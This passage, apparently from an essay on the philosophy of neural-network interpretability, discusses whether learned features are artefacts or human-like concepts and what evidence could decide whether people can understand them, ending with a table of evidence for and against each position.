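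Artefacts also weaken an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosophy of science. They argue that it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without at least approximately representing real things. But a lens flare in a photo can be used to predict the position of a lamp, even though the flare isn't part of the scene. Good predictions therefore show that a feature depends on the world in some regular way, but not that it corresponds to a particular thing in it.

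Whether a pattern is an artefact can depend on what people want from it. Lens flares are usually considered artefacts, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film. Scientists often want to control what they study. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using patterns spread across the whole molecule, which people may be unable to grasp. If biologists could use such a pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, it would probably not be an artefact, and they could rely on it even if they didn't find it intuitive.

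Freiesleben is cautious about crediting networks with human concepts. The usual argument is that people need concepts to recognise objects, so networks that recognise the same objects must have the same concepts. He finds the evidence mixed, and weak for the claim that single units represent concepts. Even the best matches he saw in Bau and colleagues' network dissection study overlapped with the human-labelled regions by only about 30%. In a follow-up, removing such units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average. A network may also give a feature the wrong importance, for example by letting a gibbon-like texture outweigh the obvious shape of a panda. He warns that people who study images of what activates a neuron tend to see the concepts they already have. Claims about alien concepts should meet the standard he sets for human ones, which includes showing that the network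 uses the concept.

### What observations could settle

Leaving aside the undefined class, strong optimism is the view that people could eventually understand every feature. The opposite view is that there is at least one feature people could never understand. No observation could settle this, because people might later understand a feature that defeats them now, and understanding one feature doesn't rule out another that they never could. Until someone defines the class in the strong principle, its defenders can also exclude any difficult network.

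The claims can be tested if they limit which descriptions count. A computer can check whether any three properties from a list of 1,000 together match a feature, because there are only about 166 million sets of three. It can't check every possible description, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can find the shortest one. The table lists evidence for and against each position.

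| Position | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand most of what matters in a given network | Usable descriptions can replace most of the network with little loss | Trained people with good tools keep failing on the parts with the largest effects |
| People with tools can't learn a given feature within a year | It is stable and a machine can learn to recognise it from examples, but people can't | Some people learn it within the year |
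| A given feature is an artefact | It disappears when engineers change the design | It appears with very different methods, and changing it in the world has the predicted effect |
| A network has a given human concept | A part tracks the concept, and removing it takes away the concept's role | Removing every part that tracks the concept changes nothing |
| Some feature will always be beyond people | None | None |
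| A whole system of concepts exists that we could never recognise | None | None |

Only argument or proof could settle the last two positions. Davidson offers an argument about what it makes sense to claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a proof and ask computer scientists and philosophers to define the explanatory classes first.
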